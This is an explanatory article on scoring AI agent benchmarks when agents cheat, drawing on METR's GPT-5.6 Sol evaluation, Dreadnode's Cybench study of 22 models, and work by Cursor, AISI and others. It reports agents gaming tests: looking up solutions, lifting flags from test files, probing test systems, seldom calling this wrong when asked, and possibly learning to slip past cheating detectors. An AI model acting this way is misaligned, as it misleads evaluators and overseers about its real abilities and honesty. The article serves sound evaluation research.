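Counting the cheated passes as successes assumes $q = 1$, and counting them as failures assumes $q = 0$. Dropping them gives the same score as $q = s/(n - c)$, which assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest (here, five out of seven). But if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck, dropping the runs removes the hardest tasks and makes the score too high.

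Dropping the tasks on which an agent cheated also rewards cheating. If the agent couldn't have solved any of the three tasks honestly, it would have scored 50% without cheating, and cheating raises its score to 71%. If cheating counts as failure, the score stays at 50%, provided the reviewers catch the cheating.

Giving unfamiliar tasks more weight does not correct for cheating, so the evaluator has to check how the agent passed. If the three tasks the agent cheated on were the least familiar and each counted three times as much as the others, its score would rise from 80% to 87.5% (14 of 16 points).

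### A model that METR could not measure

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got very different results from the three rules. Its measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, length here means how long the task takes a human expert, so the horizon measures difficulty and not how long the agent works. METR runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

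$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off. With $h$ at two hours and $\beta$ at 1, the agent would succeed on half of two-hour tasks and a third of four-hour tasks.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also reported what the other two rules would give.

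| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. If passes that an agent achieved by cheating on the longest tasks count as successes, the fitted curve may stay above 50% over the whole range of tasks, in which case the horizon is an extrapolation. Dropping those passes left METR without data for several of the informative long tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval.

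The model's rank also depends on whether cheating counts as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. METR instead used the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model probably wasn't much more capable than the best existing ones. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response.

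GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect such rates.

### Twenty-two models on the same puzzles

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), who work for the security company Dreadnode, examined how much difference it makes to count cheating as failure. They gave 22 models one attempt at each of 23 medium-difficulty puzzles under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The puzzles came from Cybench, a benchmark in which an agent has to find a weakness in a program or a cipher to recover a hidden string called a flag. The baseline prompt didn't mention cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look up the solution or take the flag from the test's own files.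 The severe prompt listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

A language model checked every run for cheating. A program then scanned the runs for signs of cheating the model had missed, the model reconsidered the disagreements, and a person settled the remaining cases. Agents could search the web for a general technique, but searching for the solution to the specific puzzle counted as cheating.

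With the baseline prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Of 210 passes, 78 involved cheating. The only model that never cheated, an old version of DeepSeek-R1, also passed no puzzles at baseline.

CAISI had earlier found successful cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench runs, a figure it called a lower bound. The comparable figure at Dreadnode's baseline is 78 out of 506 runs, or about 15%. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and earlier ones partly to counting a wider range of behaviour and partly to using a baseline that did nothing to discourage cheating.

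The table shows the number of puzzles, out of 23, that some of the models passed and solved.

| Model | Passed, baseline | Solved, baseline | Solved, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |

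Counting cheating as failure moved some models a long way down the baseline ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 went from joint second to eighth, and GPT-5.4 from joint ninth to joint fifteenth. But 186 of the 231 pairs of models kept their order. Another 13 switched, and 32 were tied under at least one of the two scoring rules.

Chance could explain many of the switches. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two sets of runs by the same model can differ by about four puzzles, and each of the 13 pairs was four or fewer apart under at least one of the two rules. Stronger evidence comes from two models that had been level. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each passed 19 puzzles, but GPT-5.5 solved 15 of them and Opus 4.8 only eight. Another leaderboard, GSO, which tests whether agents can make software run faster, offers scores adjusted for cheating. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports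 "notable reshuffles" when readers turn on the adjustment.

### Ability hidden by a disqualified run

The main weakness of the failure rule is that it can underestimate a model's ability, as the last column of the table shows. At baseline, Claude Opus 4.8 attempted to cheat on 15 of the 23 puzzles and solved the other eight. Its baseline score is 35% if cheated passes count as failures, 83% if they count as successes, and 100% if every run in which it attempted to cheat is dropped. When the prompt told it not to cheat, it solved 20 puzzles (87%), more than any other model. That result is much closer to 83% than to 35%.

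The other models showed the same tendency less strongly. The average share of puzzles solved rose from 26.1% at baseline to 36.0% with the standard prompt and 34.4% with the severe one. The researchers suggest that agents that would otherwise have looked up an answer had to attempt the puzzle, and that some succeeded.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found something similar on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended after its audit of SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting scored 87.1%, but in 63% of its successful runs it had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. Counting those runs as failures would lower its score to about 32%. When Cursor blocked the sources of those fixes and reran the test, the model scored 73.0%. If it still solved every task it had solved without cheating, it also solved about three quarters of the tasks on which it had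 cheated. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, so Opus 4.8 stayed ahead by a wider margin.

The failure rule therefore measures how often an agent does the work properly in a given setting, which is what anyone relying on it needs to know. But it can badly underestimate what the agent can do, which is a serious fault in a test of dangerous abilities such as breaking into computers, where the evaluator wants to know the most the model could achieve. Removing the opportunity to cheat and repeating the test, as Cursor did, gives a better answer than any rule for scoring the original runs, although restricting internet access may also remove legitimate help.

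Instructions not to cheat take less effort but are less dependable. Even with Dreadnode's severe prompt, eight models still got at least one pass by cheating, and some that had only used the web at baseline began to probe the test's own files and systems. In 2025, METR tried several such instructions with o3 on a single task, and they made almost no difference.

### Disagreement about what counts

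Dreadnode's baseline prompt did not forbid searching for a solution, and the agents had search tools. Of the 167 instances of cheating, 161 involved web searches. Whether those runs deserve a zero depends on whose intentions matter. NIST holds that if an agent passes in a way the evaluator didn't intend, the test has measured the wrong thing, even if the agent broke no stated rule. NIST adds that the comparison is then unfair to models that keep to the intended method. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), counts actions as cheating if they are out of scope for the task or explicitly prohibited by the rules. Under that definition, someone has to decide whether looking up a solution was out of scope.

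The same action can be helpful in one setting and dishonest in another. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent asked for a proof may reasonably consult an existing one, but a candidate in an interview may not. The benchmark therefore makes clear from the context that the agent should do its own work. The paper also reports that rewording one sentence of a chess task sharply reduced cheating. The new sentence asked the agent to show its ability against other players instead of asking it to beat the best chess programs.

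Evaluators also differ on whether to count blocked attempts to cheat. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts them, while *RSI-Master* (2026), which concerns agents that improve AI models, records them separately. Published rates of cheating may therefore not be comparable. *OWE-Bench* counts a run as cheating only when the agent's commands themselves show that it meant to cheat, and a person checks every finding. It also publishes eleven borderline cases that it left out, so readers who disagree can recalculate the scores.

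### Cheating that nobody detects

A penalty applies only to the cheating that reviewers find. If they catch two of the three cheated passes in the invented example, the agent scores 60% instead of 50%. An equally able agent that cheated more obviously would rank below it.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compared its automatic cheating detector with the judgements of another benchmark's auditors. The detector flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which the auditors had found cheating. It missed the other because the record it read did not include the relevant program.

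In 2025, METR compared two methods of detecting cheating on a set of runs by an earlier Claude model. It found three cheating runs by looking for suspiciously high scores and four by having another model read the runs. Both methods caught two of the same runs, so METR found five in total. If the methods miss cheating runs independently, the usual estimate of the true total is $3 \times 4 / 2 = 6$, one more than METR found. These counts are tiny, and both methods would probably miss a carefully hidden cheat, so the real total could be higher.

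Asking a model about its behavior doesn't reliably identify cheating. Every model AISI checked on its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models about their behavior afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't discuss the cheating. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds, and its staff read the runs behind every capability result it publishes.

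Phan and colleagues put the overall cheating rates of nine recent agents between 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok 4.7. They warn that a low rate shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that the researchers had planned. Developers could also lower the rate without making a model more honest. METR cautioned in 2025 that if developers train a model against a cheating detector, it may learn to cheat in ways the detector misses.
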